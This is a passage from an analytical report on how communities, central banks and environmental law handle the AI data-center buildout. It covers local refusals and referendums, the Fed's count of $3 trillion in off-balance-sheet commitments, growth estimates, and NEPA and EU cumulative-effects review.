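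Brookings sees the local fights as part of a contest over whether elected institutions or a small number of executives control AI. On this view, a town's refusal is a legitimate check even if its stated reason is noise, because residents have not been offered a vote on anything larger. Campaign funding is also unequal, since one pro-AI group started with $140 million. The argument is convincing as a defense of the right to refuse, but less so as a way to govern AI, because a town has no say over what the computers do once another town accepts them. A wealthy town's refusal may also shift the noise and power lines to a poorer town that needs the tax revenue.

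One advantage of refusals over approvals is that governments can usually undo them. Maine's moratoria expire after six months, and a council can repeal a zoning rule at its next meeting, while a gas plant built for a data center may run for decades. The main exception is when another place accepts the project in the meantime.

Residents can't always get a vote on data centers. In Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled in March 2026 that voters could not hold a referendum on tax incentives for a data center. In Marana, Arizona, the town clerk rejected about 2,800 signatures because the petitions lacked legal descriptions of the land.

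In Ohio, a group hopes to hold a statewide vote in 2027 on a constitutional amendment to ban large data centers. The version the state's attorney general approved in March for signature gathering would ban any data center above 25 megawatts. The group will probably need more signatures than it would have needed in 2026, because the requirement depends on turnout in the last election for governor and turnout this November set a record, according to *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers* (Kasler, 2026). The vote would apply to the whole state, but it would still only decide how large data centers can be, not what runs inside them.

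## How central banks came to count AI commitments

The voters, regulators and ministers who ruled on AI infrastructure each saw only part of it. By late 2026, central bankers had come closest to seeing all of it. They wanted to know who would lose money if the buildout failed.

On November 13, 2026, the US Federal Reserve published its twice-yearly Financial Stability Report. It had a section on borrowing for data centers, which none of the previous five editions had, as Lichtenberg noted in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (2026). Fed staff found that Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle had together signed more than $1 trillion of leases that had not yet begun, and had made more than $2 trillion of other commitments through take-or-pay contracts and residual value guarantees.

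None of this counts as debt. The seven companies' debt was much smaller, roughly $800 billion. Fed governor Michael Barr said in a November 16 speech that this debt would pass that level by the end of the year, but EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) reports that it had already done so by midyear.

### What the $3 trillion measures

Barr called the $3 trillion a "potential maximum nominal value", and the Fed warned against comparing it directly with debt, partly because the Fed didn't discount future payments. A 15-year lease at $100 million a year counts as $1.5 billion, but a company that earns 6 percent on its money could cover all 15 payments by setting aside about $970 million today.

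Another reason is that a guarantor rarely has to pay the maximum. Meta's guarantee for its Louisiana campus, for instance, would cost it nothing if the campus kept its value.

The promises can also overlap. Suppose Oracle agrees to buy $10 billion of chips from Nvidia, and Nvidia promises $3 billion to the factory that makes them. The total rises by $13 billion, although the chips cost Oracle only $10 billion. But the list leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, whose contracts led some of the seven to make promises of their own. It also leaves out smaller cloud companies and the utilities that are building power plants. So the total that everyone has committed to AI could be higher or lower than $3 trillion.

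The figure is more useful for the Fed's purpose of finding losses that might surprise investors. Makers of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, sometimes guarantee the resale value of chips that a customer has pledged as security for a loan. These guarantees cost them little while demand is strong, but if demand collapses, they have to pay just as their own sales fall.

### Why the promises were hard to see

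American accounting rules put a lease on the tenant's balance sheet, which lists what a company owns and owes, only when the landlord hands over the building. A company that signs in 2026 for a data center due in 2028 therefore shows no liability for two years. Purchase contracts work similarly, because a buyer normally owes nothing until the seller delivers. A guarantor records only what the guarantee is worth at the start, which may be a small part of the most it could have to pay.

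These rules make sense for measuring what a company owes today, because a tenant usually owes no rent if the landlord never finishes the building. But they also let a company commit to ten years of spending without much change in its reported debt.

Companies have to describe large commitments in the notes to their accounts, but they count them differently. One may list only contracts that it can't cancel, while another may include everything it has ordered. Large American companies once had to publish a table of their debts, leases and purchase obligations, arranged by when the payments fell due, with a common definition of a purchase obligation. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American securities markets, dropped this requirement in November 2020, saying that most of the information was already elsewhere in the filings. Companies must still discuss their important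 obligations, and some still publish a table, as Anthropic did, but it now takes outsiders more work to add up commitments across several companies.

Separate companies that own data centers, such as the joint venture behind Meta's Louisiana campus, also owe some of the debt. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) argues in *Financing the AI Buildout* that such structures obscure contingent obligations, which a company must honor only if something goes wrong. He attributes the spread of these structures to a shortage of cash. Capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025. He expected it to exceed $800 billion in 2026, which would be the first time it surpassed the cash their businesses bring in.

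Anyone with enough time could have followed a large part of these commitments in public filings. The rating agency Moody's had already counted $969 billion of data center leases at the five largest American hyperscalers at the end of 2025, of which $662 billion had not begun, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026). The Fed's figure of more than $1 trillion for the middle of 2026 covers two more companies, but most of the increase probably came from new leases.

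### Adding up construction projects

Fed economists had also tried to measure the buildout itself. America's national accounts, the statistics behind GDP, have no single category for data centers. Brandsaas, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Aggregate Data Center Investment with Project-level Data*, therefore added spending on data center buildings to the amount by which business spending on computers exceeded its trend from 2015 to 2022. This gives only a rough figure for past investment, because it would also include an unusual surge in purchases of office laptops.

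To look ahead, the economists used records from Dodge Construction Network, a company that tracks building projects from the first plans to completion. Developers had abandoned about 33 percent of planned data centers, and typically took about a year to start building the others. The economists simulated which plans would go ahead and spread each project's cost evenly over its construction period.

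Suppose developers announce three projects of $12 billion each in January and, in line with the average, abandon one and start the other two the following January. If construction takes 24 months, each of those two adds $500 million of investment a month, for a total of $1 billion a month. Repeating this calculation for every project in the records gives a national forecast.

The method reproduced the recent official figures fairly well. Using records up to September 2025, it predicted that investment would rise from an annual rate of $60 billion in late 2024 to $180 billion in late 2025 and $370 billion by the second quarter of 2026. For 2027 the forecast ranged from $360 billion, if developers announced new plans at a quarter of their 2024–2025 pace, to $930 billion, if they announced them at twice that pace.

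This range is some of the better evidence on how far existing plans determined investment. They largely did so for about a year, but investment at the end of 2027 depended mostly on plans that nobody had yet made. Even if new plans had fallen steeply, investment in 2027 would have stayed near its mid-2026 level, which was about six times as high as in late 2024. The economists also found that developers rarely abandon a project once construction has begun, so a government that wanted to slow the buildout would have had most influence during the year of planning.

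The abandonment rate is the weakest part of the forecast. It comes from a period when most data centers were smaller and power was easier to get. If many recent plans are duplicates, as on PJM's grid, developers will drop more than a third of them.

Other measures give very different totals. Downing (2026), in *Spending on U.S. data center buildings hits record $85 billion annual pace*, reports that American spending on data center buildings reached an annual rate of $85 billion in 2026, up 73 percent in a year, but that the official construction figures leave out the servers and racks. Van Nieuwerburgh's $800 billion covers five companies' entire worldwide investment. A legislator who asked how much is going into AI infrastructure could therefore be told $85 billion, $370 billion or $800 billion. Even the number of buildings is uncertain. Yglesias (2026), in *There’s an awful lot we don’t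 know about data centers*, says he gave up on an article because he couldn't find out how many data centers were built in 2025.

### Two central banks' warnings

Until recently, the hyperscalers paid for most of their data centers out of profits, but they and their suppliers have begun to borrow heavily. The Fed found that borrowing for advanced computing had passed $680 billion by October 2026, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. This borrowing made up about 31 percent of new investment-grade bonds (those that rating agencies consider fairly safe) from companies outside finance in 2026, up from under 6 percent in 2023. An insurer that buys a broad selection of these new bonds now puts almost a third of the money into AI infrastructure, even if it never decided to invest in AI.

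In a survey for the Fed's report, 87 percent of market contacts (about 20 of 23) named AI as a major risk to the financial system in the autumn, up from 50 percent (about 10 of 20) in May, though the samples were small. Not all of them were worried about investment. Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) lists cyberattacks among their concerns, along with complex financing and the possibility that disappointing AI earnings would bring down share prices. Sentiment about AI had been a new item in the same survey a year earlier, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Fed* (2025).

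The Bank of England followed on November 26 with its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), which described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that stress in one market was becoming more likely to spread to others. "Circular" means that suppliers fund their own customers. Large cloud companies and chipmakers hold more than $100 billion of shares in AI developers and cloud start-ups, which spend the money on computing and chips from their investors, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026). Barr pointed out that the developers and start-ups will eventually need paying customers of their own.

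The Bank of England put the hyperscalers' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion (Morningstar, *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*, 2026). The Fed's figures come to about $3.8 trillion once debt is included, but the two totals are not directly comparable because they cover different companies. Unlike the Fed's list, the Bank's includes SpaceX and leaves out Nvidia and Broadcom (Faisal, *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*, 2026). The Bank also expected hyperscalers to issue about 8 percent of investment-grade bonds in 2026, compared with the Fed's 31 percent. The Bank's share is lower because it counted fewer borrowers and compared them with a worldwide market.

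Neither central bank predicted a crisis. Barr worried that hedge funds, which borrow heavily to invest, might have to sell many assets at once. He was less concerned about direct losses, because the debt behind the boom was still limited and the largest banks had plenty of capital. The Fed also estimated that the largest American banks had close to $1 trillion of exposure to companies involved in the buildout, including utilities and private lenders. It checks such exposures in its annual stress test of whether banks could survive a severe downturn.

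The warnings came with no limit on lending for AI. Along with its report, the Bank of England even set out measures to reduce British banks' capital requirements, which Faisal says would free about £100 billion for lending of all kinds. Both institutions were asking whether the financial system could survive a failure of the buildout. Their laws don't require them to decide how large the buildout should be.

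### How much growth comes from AI investment

A government may find it hard to slow AI if the economy has come to depend on it. Slowing it would then take jobs and savings from people who have never signed an AI contract. The size of those losses depends partly on how much AI investment contributes to growth, and economists disagree widely about that.

Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, calculated that information processing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of American growth in the first half of 2025, although they made up only 4 percent of the economy. Jan Hatzius, the chief economist of Goldman Sachs, argued in early 2026 that AI investment had added very little to growth in 2025. Both positions can be defended because the two economists were addressing different questions.

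The main disagreement is over imports. GDP measures what a country produces, so statisticians subtract imports from total spending. When an American company buys a $1 million server made in Taiwan, investment and imports each rise by $1 million, and American GDP stays the same. Furman's figure counts the investment without subtracting the imports.

Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a one-gigawatt AI campus costs about $41 billion, including about $27 billion for computing equipment. If companies import 90 percent of that equipment, about $25 billion goes abroad and $16 billion, or about 40 percent of the total, adds to American GDP. That share is smaller if the building also contains imported parts.

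Economists also define AI investment in different ways. The research group Epoch AI adds up construction, networking equipment and the part of computer spending above trend. *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells, 2026) reports that researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis use equipment, software, research and development, and data center construction. This broad definition includes a good deal of ordinary business software.

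None of these estimates directly shows how much the country would have grown without AI. Furman cautioned that interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, and that other industries would have grown more. The Bank of England also thinks AI investment may be raising global real interest rates. The Kansas City Fed's *Has the Investment Boom Expanded U.S. Productive Capacity?* finds that American manufacturing capacity has grown almost entirely in computers, communications equipment and semiconductors. In other manufacturing industries, capacity remains below its pre-pandemic level, and where the buildout strains American suppliers, prices and imports have risen. If data centers are taking resources from other industries, those industries could recover some of them in a slowdown.

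### The argument that America can't afford to stop

On November 24, 2025, White House adviser David Sacks cited a Wall Street Journal report that AI investment accounted for half of GDP growth. "A reversal would risk recession," he wrote. "We can't afford to go backwards." At the time, the Trump administration was trying to stop states from regulating AI, so the warning was also an argument against new rules.

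The argument is stronger than the import figures suggest, because growth depends on the change in investment. Suppose AI investment rises from $400 billion to $600 billion in a $30 trillion economy, and 40 percent of the increase is spent on American production. That adds about 0.3 percentage points to growth. If investment then stays at $600 billion, it adds nothing the next year, so growth would slow, other things equal, even though the buildout hasn't shrunk. If investment returns to $400 billion, it subtracts about 0.3 points.

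A complete halt to AI investment would do more economic damage as the buildout grew. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that investment will average about 3.6 percent of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share of the economy than America's canal, railroad or highway booms took. If 40 percent of that investment is American production, a sudden stop would remove about 1.4 percent of GDP. In an economy growing by 2 percent a year, this alone would leave very little growth.

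Falling share prices would add to the damage. In one week of November 2026, Nasdaq companies lost more than $4 trillion of market value, although prices partly recovered. If that loss lasted, fell entirely on Americans, and led them to cut their yearly spending by 3 cents for every dollar lost, spending would fall by $120 billion, or about 0.4 percent of GDP. Barr also warned that disappointing returns could reduce both investment and consumer spending.

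Sacks was probably right that a sudden reversal would risk a recession, at least once the buildout had grown beyond its 2025 size. That risk is a reason to avoid a sudden stop, but not much of a reason to avoid a gradual slowdown, which would give other industries time to expand. A government that feared a recession could also protect jobs without protecting the buildout, by cutting taxes or paying for other construction, and the Fed could lower interest rates.

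In the same month, a dispute arose over whether the government would protect AI companies themselves. On November 5, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a conference that a federal "backstop", or guarantee, could help finance AI chips. Critics took this as a request for taxpayers to cover OpenAI's losses. Friar said later that day that the company was not seeking a backstop and that the word had muddied her point. Sacks wrote the next day that there would be no federal bailout for AI, because the country had at least five major companies building frontier models and others would replace any that failed. Altman also rejected guarantees for OpenAI's data centers, although the company had asked the White House in October to extend a tax credit for chip factories to data centers.

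Sacks's two statements are consistent if only one company fails, but harder to reconcile if several fail together, which is more likely when they share suppliers and lenders. A government that believes the country can't risk a reversal would be under great pressure to prevent one. Investors who expect a rescue have a reason to lend more, which makes the buildout larger and the rescue harder to refuse. The Fed had done a little to prepare for such questions by November 2026. Its chair, Kevin Warsh, said that month that staff had begun to model scenarios ranging from an AI boom to a disappointment.

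By then, the claim that the economy depended on data centers had also entered local politics. CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth* reports economists' concern that opposition to data centers could cut off a critical source of American investment. By this argument, a town that refuses a data center hurts the whole country's economy. But one town's refusal has little effect on national growth. And if the country had become so dependent on data centers that it couldn't let towns refuse them, that would be a reason to ask who had approved the dependence.

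### What was left after the telecom crash

Some people think that worries about lock-in are premature because a crash would undo the commitments. They usually point to the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s, when companies borrowed heavily to lay fiber-optic cable, expecting internet traffic to grow even faster than it did. When the money ran out, many failed. Global Crossing, which had spent billions of dollars on a worldwide network, went bankrupt in January 2002. An investor from Singapore later bought 61.5 percent of the reorganized company for $250 million.

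The crash canceled contracts, wiped out shareholders and stopped most new construction within a few years, which shows that even very large financial commitments can disappear quickly. But the internet kept growing, and the cables stayed in the ground. Much of the fiber lay unused for years before its cheap capacity helped companies deliver streaming video and cloud computing.

AI companies entered 2026 in better financial shape than the telecom companies of the 1990s boom. Barr said that the large cloud companies had not yet surpassed that boom's totals for capital spending and borrowing. Yicai's *美联储重磅报告* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Fed's report, adds that the pace of investment may soon exceed that of the 1990s. It also says that strong cash flows had kept the cloud companies from borrowing as much, at least until 2026. They could survive a bad year that would have bankrupted a telecom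 start-up. A crash is therefore less likely to undo their commitments, since a solvent company has to keep paying.

Weaker companies have less protection. Faisal reports that CoreWeave's bonds due in 2031 recently traded at about 74 cents on the dollar, yielding around 18 percent. A company that had to borrow at that rate could build very little, so lenders can slow part of the buildout even while the hyperscalers keep building.

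Short chip lifetimes also make AI capacity easier to lose than fiber. Companies usually write off servers over five or six years, and some critics think the servers become outdated sooner. If investment stopped, most of the $27 billion of equipment in a one-gigawatt campus would be obsolete within that time. The campus's other $14 billion or so, in buildings and power equipment, would last much longer. The grid connection might be the most valuable part, since it would save a new owner years of waiting.

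Someone will probably use the chips until they wear out. If a chip and its cooling draw 1.3 kilowatts and electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, power costs about 10 cents an hour. Suppose the chip rents for $2 an hour before a crash and 20 cents after it. The original owner may be unable to repay its loans, but a new owner who bought the chip cheaply would still earn money by running it. For the first few years, a crash might make computing power much cheaper for anyone who wanted to train a model.

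So a crash would stop new investment quickly, reduce capacity slowly, and leave most power plants in place. It would also be another large outcome that nobody chose. Each lender could sensibly refuse to renew a loan because others were refusing, and together they could end the buildout even if none had a view on whether society should have more AI.

### What financial totals miss about the use of AI

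Like the power contracts, the leases and guarantees in the Fed's count don't show what anyone will use the computers for. The hyperscalers also run many ordinary websites and business programs on the same kinds of infrastructure, so some of the $3 trillion may have little to do with AI.

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 18 percent of American firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025, while about 41 percent of people in another survey said in November that they used generative AI for work. Both figures can be right because large firms employ many people and some workers use AI without their employer's involvement. But someone who asks a chatbot to correct one email a month can count as a user just like someone who runs dozens of AI agents all day.

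*The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) brings together public data on what AI systems can do and cost, how much firms invest in and use them, and what happens to productivity and jobs. These data cover more than a count of commitments would, but *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* (Economic Innovation Group, 2026) stresses how difficult AI's economic effects are to measure. Even a reliable measure of productivity would leave out uses of AI that matter for other reasons, such as a government's surveillance of its citizens.

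## Environmental law on cumulative effects

The central banks chose to add up AI commitments, but American environmental law has tried for more than fifty years to make federal agencies add up the effects of small decisions. The Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees this law, explains why in its handbook *Considering Cumulative Effects Under the National Environmental Policy Act* (1997), quoting Odum's phrase "the tyranny of small decisions". It notes that more than 400 local, state and federal agencies may make decisions that affect a single mile of the San Francisco Bay delta.

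### What agencies had to count

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, or NEPA, applies when a federal agency proposes a major action, such as building a highway or granting a permit. If the action could do significant harm, the agency writes an environmental impact statement, which describes the effects and compares alternatives. If the agency isn't sure, it can first write a shorter environmental assessment. It can skip both for a categorical exclusion, a type of action that normally does no significant harm. As Dobkin (2025) explains in *NEPA Narrowed*, the agency must take a "hard look" at the effects and decide openly, but it can still approve a harmful project.

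In 1978 the Council issued detailed rules for all federal agencies. The rules defined a cumulative impact as the effect of an action added to the effects of other "past, present, and reasonably foreseeable future actions", whoever takes them. An agency reviewing a dam therefore had to consider private farms and city water systems that drew on the same river.

The rules also required agencies to review connected projects together. If an airport lengthens its runway to handle more passengers, it has to assess the larger terminal and new access roads in the same document. Splitting a project to make each part look harmless is called segmentation. In 2014, a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., found that FERC, the energy regulator, had wrongly reviewed four connected upgrades to a gas pipeline one at a time. An opinion in *Delaware Riverkeeper Network v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission*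 criticized FERC for leaving out one upgrade because it was at least 25 miles away.

An agency that plans a whole program may have to write a programmatic statement, which assesses many projects at once. In 1973 the same court ruled that the Atomic Energy Commission had to write one for its program to develop breeder reactors, which make more nuclear fuel than they use. According to *Comprehensive Planning Under NEPA*, the court held that separate statements for each test reactor were not enough. The ruling made the government examine a technology while it was still under development. But a single agency ran the breeder program, and no federal agency runs American AI development that way.

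### Five data centers on one river

The handbook divides an assessment into eleven steps, and an invented river can illustrate most of them. Suppose a company asks a federal agency for permission to cool a data center with river water, 3 million gallons of which would evaporate each day. Analysts first choose a resource to study. They pick the river's flow because fish die when the water is too low. They set the boundary around the whole watershed because the river extends beyond the county. They look ahead to 2040 and concentrate on a dry August, when the flow is lowest.

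Next they need a baseline and a threshold. Suppose the river would naturally carry 100 million gallons a day in a dry August, and fish need at least 60 million.

| Use of the river | Water consumed (million gallons a day) | Flow left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 |
| Existing farms and towns | 25 | 75 |
| The proposed data center | 3 | 72 |
| Four other data centers with pending applications | 12 | 60 |
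| Expected growth of the towns | 2 | 58 |

An official who considered only the first data center would see that it leaves 72 million gallons, well above the threshold, but all the foreseeable uses together leave too little for the fish. The official needs a running total to see the problem, as with the shared grid that could absorb only 30 projects.

Effects can also interact. If the towns discharge the same amount of pollution into 58 million gallons as they did into 75 million, the concentration rises by 29 percent.

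The last steps are to look for better alternatives and to monitor the results. If all five data centers used cooling systems that evaporated only 1 million gallons a day each, 68 million would remain. But such systems often need more electricity, so they may replace some of the harm to the river with air pollution around a power plant.

The result depends heavily on which projects the agency counts as reasonably foreseeable. If it includes only two of the four pending applications, 64 million gallons remain and the first data center passes easily. Counting all four could also be wrong, since developers often apply for sites they never use. If each project has an independent 50% chance of going ahead, the expected flow is 64 million gallons, but there is a 1 in 16 chance that all four go ahead and the flow falls below 60 million. That chance is higher during a boom, because the same demand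 drives all four projects. An assessment that gave only the expected flow would leave out this risk.

### Coal mines without a regional plan

In July 1973 several environmental organizations sued over coal mining in the Northern Great Plains, an area covering parts of Wyoming, Montana and the Dakotas. The Interior Department and other agencies were approving leases and mining plans there, and the department was also reviewing its national coal-leasing program. The organizations wanted an impact statement for the region before officials approved more development.

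An appeals court thought officials were contemplating a regional plan, and it proposed a test for when judges could require work on an environmental impact statement before any formal proposal. Judges would consider how likely and imminent the plan was, how much officials could already know about its effects, how severe those effects would be, and whether "irretrievable commitments" were already closing off options, which is essentially a question about lock-in.

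In *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976), the Supreme Court rejected the test because NEPA requires an impact statement when an agency makes a proposal, and the government had proposals for individual mines and for the nation but none for the region. The Court added that without a regional plan, nobody could predict how much mining there would be or say what the alternatives were, so a regional statement would be "little more than a study".

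The Court did agree that an agency must consider coal proposals together if they are pending at the same time and have a cumulative effect on a region. But it let agencies choose the region and ignore projects that companies were only contemplating. Agencies could also approve one mine and treat it as part of the existing environment when the next application came in. Some caution was reasonable here, since the government said the region had only 30 active or proposed mines in 90,000 square miles.

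*Kleppe* leaves a gap that matters for AI, because an agency must review the whole only when someone proposes the whole, and no one proposes an aggregate. If the five applications on the example river reach one agency together, it has to add up their effects. If they arrive a year apart, and the towns have already grown, the river will have 61 million gallons left after the first four data centers and would have 58 million after the fifth. An agency that keeps a running total can still save the fish by refusing the fifth, but it will be too late for the cheaper solution of designing all five to use less water. If the applications go to different agencies, or the data centers need no federal approval at all, NEPA may not require anyone to add up the effects.

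Justice Thurgood Marshall, joined by Justice William Brennan, dissented from the part of the ruling that kept courts from stepping in early. He argued that when a court orders a review after an agency has made its basic decision, the agency is likely to use the review to justify that decision. Stopping by then may also cost more than going ahead, as with a half-built project.

The Court's practical objection is weaker for data centers than it was for coal, because the Fed's economists could forecast investment about a year ahead even without a national plan. But a forecast doesn't give anyone the authority to choose between a large buildout and a small one.

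### How well agencies did the sums

The handbook estimated that agencies wrote about 45,000 environmental assessments in a typical year, compared with 450 full impact statements. Most small decisions therefore received only the shorter review, which focuses on whether a single project has significant effects.

McCold and Holman, whose study the handbook summarizes, examined 89 environmental assessments that agencies announced in the first half of 1992. Only 35 mentioned cumulative impacts, and nearly half of those gave no evidence for their conclusions, so only about a fifth of the sample supported what it said about cumulative impacts. The sample is old and leaves out full impact statements, which tend to be more rigorous, and practice improved somewhat after the handbook appeared. Still, the study suggests that for more than a decade agencies often ignored a binding rule.

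Full impact statements could also omit large effects. State officials told federal auditors that the statement for one highway expansion left out the new development the project would encourage, which would be enough to exceed the state's planning limits by 100 percent.

The 1992 sample can't show whether better analysis would have changed any decisions. The handbook, issued by the office in charge of the NEPA rules, blamed small, accumulating effects for much of the unwanted environmental change that had continued under NEPA. But nobody knows how much worse that change would have been without the rules.

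### The case for narrower reviews

Reformers argue that NEPA reviews have grown far beyond what Congress intended. Dobkin writes that lawsuits made the reviews broader, slower and more expensive. Bloomberg Law's *Kavanaugh Urges NEPA Course Correction* quotes Justice Brett Kavanaugh calling NEPA "a blunt and haphazard tool" that opponents use to stop or delay construction. Cumulative effects are easy to sue over because opponents can almost always name another project that the agency should have counted. Even the handbook acknowledged that agencies were still fighting costly cases over how much their reviews should cover.

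Clean energy developers have complained too, and in 2023 Congress and President Biden shortened many reviews. Delay is expensive for data center developers, so they may also care more about the length of a review than about its findings.

Kranz and Perls (2025) reply in *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County* that NEPA rarely causes significant delays. When it does, they say, the reason is often too few staff combined with inconsistent and overlapping standards. They think cutting reviews and public comment too far could cause further delay by provoking more lawsuits. Both sides may be partly right, since a law can have little effect on most projects and still delay a few large ones for years.

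The time that reviews take is also a reason to do more programmatic reviews. If ten companies each spend six months studying the same river, together they do 60 months of work. One 18-month study could serve all ten, and later applicants would have a much shorter wait.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In 2024 an appeals court held that the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) had never had authority to issue binding rules, according to Venable's *CEQ Formally Rescinds Its NEPA Implementing Regulations* (2026). Trump then directed the Council to withdraw its regulations implementing the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). The Council's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2025) withdrew them effective April 11, 2025, and the Council published a final rule confirming this on January 8, 2026. The White House's *CEQ Fixes Decades-Long Permitting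 Failure Through Deregulation* (2026) presented the withdrawal as a completed reform.

Agencies now work mainly under their own procedures, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The first Trump administration dropped the cumulative-effects requirement in 2020, and the Biden administration restored it in 2022. This time, Kranz and Perls report, the Council advised agencies to avoid the term "cumulative" effects altogether. In nonbinding guidance from September 2025, the Council said agencies need to consider only the "proposed action at hand", according to Harvard EELP's *CEQ Released New Guidance on NEPA Reviews* (2026).

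In May 2025 the Supreme Court also narrowed what NEPA itself requires. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of a basin in Utah. The federal board that approved the railway had acknowledged that it could lead to more drilling and refining but had not studied those effects in detail. The Court held, 8 to 0, that the board didn't have to, because the effects would come from projects separate in time or place, as SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* summarizes. Judges must also give agencies "substantial deference" on how far a review should reach. Three of the eight justices would have ruled more narrowly, on the ground that the board had no power to reject the railway over the oil it would carry.

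The drilling in *Seven County* would have been a consequence of the railway. Five data centers on a river don't cause one another, so the ruling doesn't directly settle whether an agency must add up their effects. Kranz and Perls nevertheless think the ruling puts that requirement in doubt, because the Court emphasized the single "proposed project" and the 1978 rules are no longer in force. The Court assumed that other agencies would review the other projects, which won't happen if those projects are exempt from review.

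*NEPA's Shrinking Horizon* points out that agencies can still choose to look more widely. Legal Planet's *A Critical Analysis of the Seven Counties Opinion* (2025) also describes an exception for projects so closely linked that they amount to one project under the agency's authority.

Lower courts have mostly sided with agencies since then, as O'Connor, Schneider and colleagues (2026) show in *One Year After Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. One court let FERC review a pipeline expansion without counting compressor replacements it had already approved. Another let the Forest Service assess a mine without considering a separate housing development. A third said that courts should defer even more to agencies on environmental assessments, the kind of document in which McCold and Holman found so little analysis.

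*Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (July 2025), a White House executive order, covers data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI, along with the power plants, transmission lines and chip factories that support them. It directs agencies to find or create categorical exclusions for these projects. It also presumes that federal aid below half of a project's cost doesn't give an agency enough control to trigger NEPA. A $10 billion data center could therefore receive $4.9 billion in federal loans without an environmental review of the loans.

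The order uses a programmatic approach where this would speed up construction. Agencies are to consult once about the effects that the next ten years of common building work at the chosen federal sites will have on endangered species. The same officials could in principle study the data centers' combined use of water and power, but the order doesn't direct them to.

NEPA can still stop a project. An Interior Department appeals board suspended approval of the first data center on federal land, in Nevada, according to Law360's *Interior Board Stays BLM Data Center Approval In Nevada*. Officials had relied on an environmental review of a solar power plant, and the board thought opponents would probably show that this broke the law. The suspension isn't a final ruling, and it concerns whether officials reviewed the right project, a much more basic requirement than assessing the combined effects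 of several projects.

### Statewide reviews that nobody proposed

Several states have their own environmental review laws, some of which have reached further than NEPA. In Wisconsin, an environmental group asked a court in July 2026 to cancel a permit for the OpenAI and Oracle campus in Port Washington, as Farah (2026) reported in *Lawsuit*. In October, the Sierra Club (2026) announced a settlement that requires Wisconsin's Department of Natural Resources to review the environmental effects of data center development statewide.

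This review is close to what the organizations in *Kleppe* wanted, because no company or agency had proposed a statewide buildout. But getting it took a lawsuit over one campus, which already had state permits.

New York's moratorium gives officials time to work out how to measure data centers' effects, as Randolph (2026) explains in *Why New York State put giant data centers on hold*. The Public Service Commission, which regulates utilities, drafted a plan for the state's study. Twenty-four groups objected in November that the draft dealt mainly with grid connections and neglected water, air quality, noise and energy bills, according to readMedia's *Protect New Yorkers From AI Data Centers!* (2026). They also wanted defined roles for the state's environment and health departments. The groups are campaigners, but their complaint reflects a real difficulty, because an agency asked to study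 a whole industry will naturally start with the part it regulates.

Other disputes are about whether a data center gets a proper review. In September 2026 a California judge ordered a full review of one project after the county had treated its permits as ministerial, as Dodd (2026) reported in *Judge rules data center project must undergo full environmental review*. Officials must grant a ministerial permit if the application meets fixed standards, so they have no reason to consider other uses of the same water. In Minnesota, a court found that the review of a data center project in Faribault broke state law, according to the Minnesota Center for Environmental Advocacy's *Data Centers*.

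### Strategic assessment in the European Union

The European Union has a separate law for reviewing plans before anyone applies to build a particular project. Its directive on strategic environmental assessment, adopted in 2001, covers public plans that set the terms for later building permits in fields such as energy, industry, telecommunications and land use. The authority preparing a plan must describe reasonable alternatives and cumulative effects, consult the public before adopting the plan, and monitor its effects afterward.

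This brings the review forward to a stage when changes are cheaper. If a region zoned land along the example river for data centers, it would have to consider all of them before the first company applied. But the directive applies only where there is a plan. The EU's highest court has interpreted "plan" broadly, to include plans that the law regulates but doesn't oblige anyone to adopt. Five unrelated applications still aren't a plan, so Europe has a gap similar to the one in *Kleppe*.

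Authorities have applied the directive to data centers mainly through local land-use plans. The Dutch town of Zeewolde prepared an environmental report for a plan that would have let Meta build a very large data center. The council adopted the plan in December 2021, but Meta abandoned the project the following year after national opposition. The report covered one campus rather than the country's data centers as a group.

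A separate EU directive governs individual projects. Apple applied to build one data hall at Athenry, Ireland, under a master plan for eight. In 2019 Ireland's Supreme Court held that planners had to assess the hall in the application, but had to take the rest of the plan into account only as far as practically possible. This duty is stronger than the one American agencies have after *Seven County*, but it still allowed planners to approve the first hall without fully assessing all eight.

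The directive on plans doesn't require a combined assessment of the EU's gigafactory program. It applies to national, regional and local authorities, not to the European Commission, and it exempts financial and budget plans. The Commission's own impact assessment could have covered the combined effects, but officials skipped it. Local authorities may still have to assess the land-use plan for each site, which could produce seven separate assessments and none of the program as a whole.

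## What the cases share and how a scan could detect such decisions

In six of the eight cases, companies, regulators, governments or voters made or refused commitments. In the other two, central banks and environmental agencies tried to add up what others were doing.

| Case | Size and duration | Exit cost and who pays | Who decided, and on what question | Who saw the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
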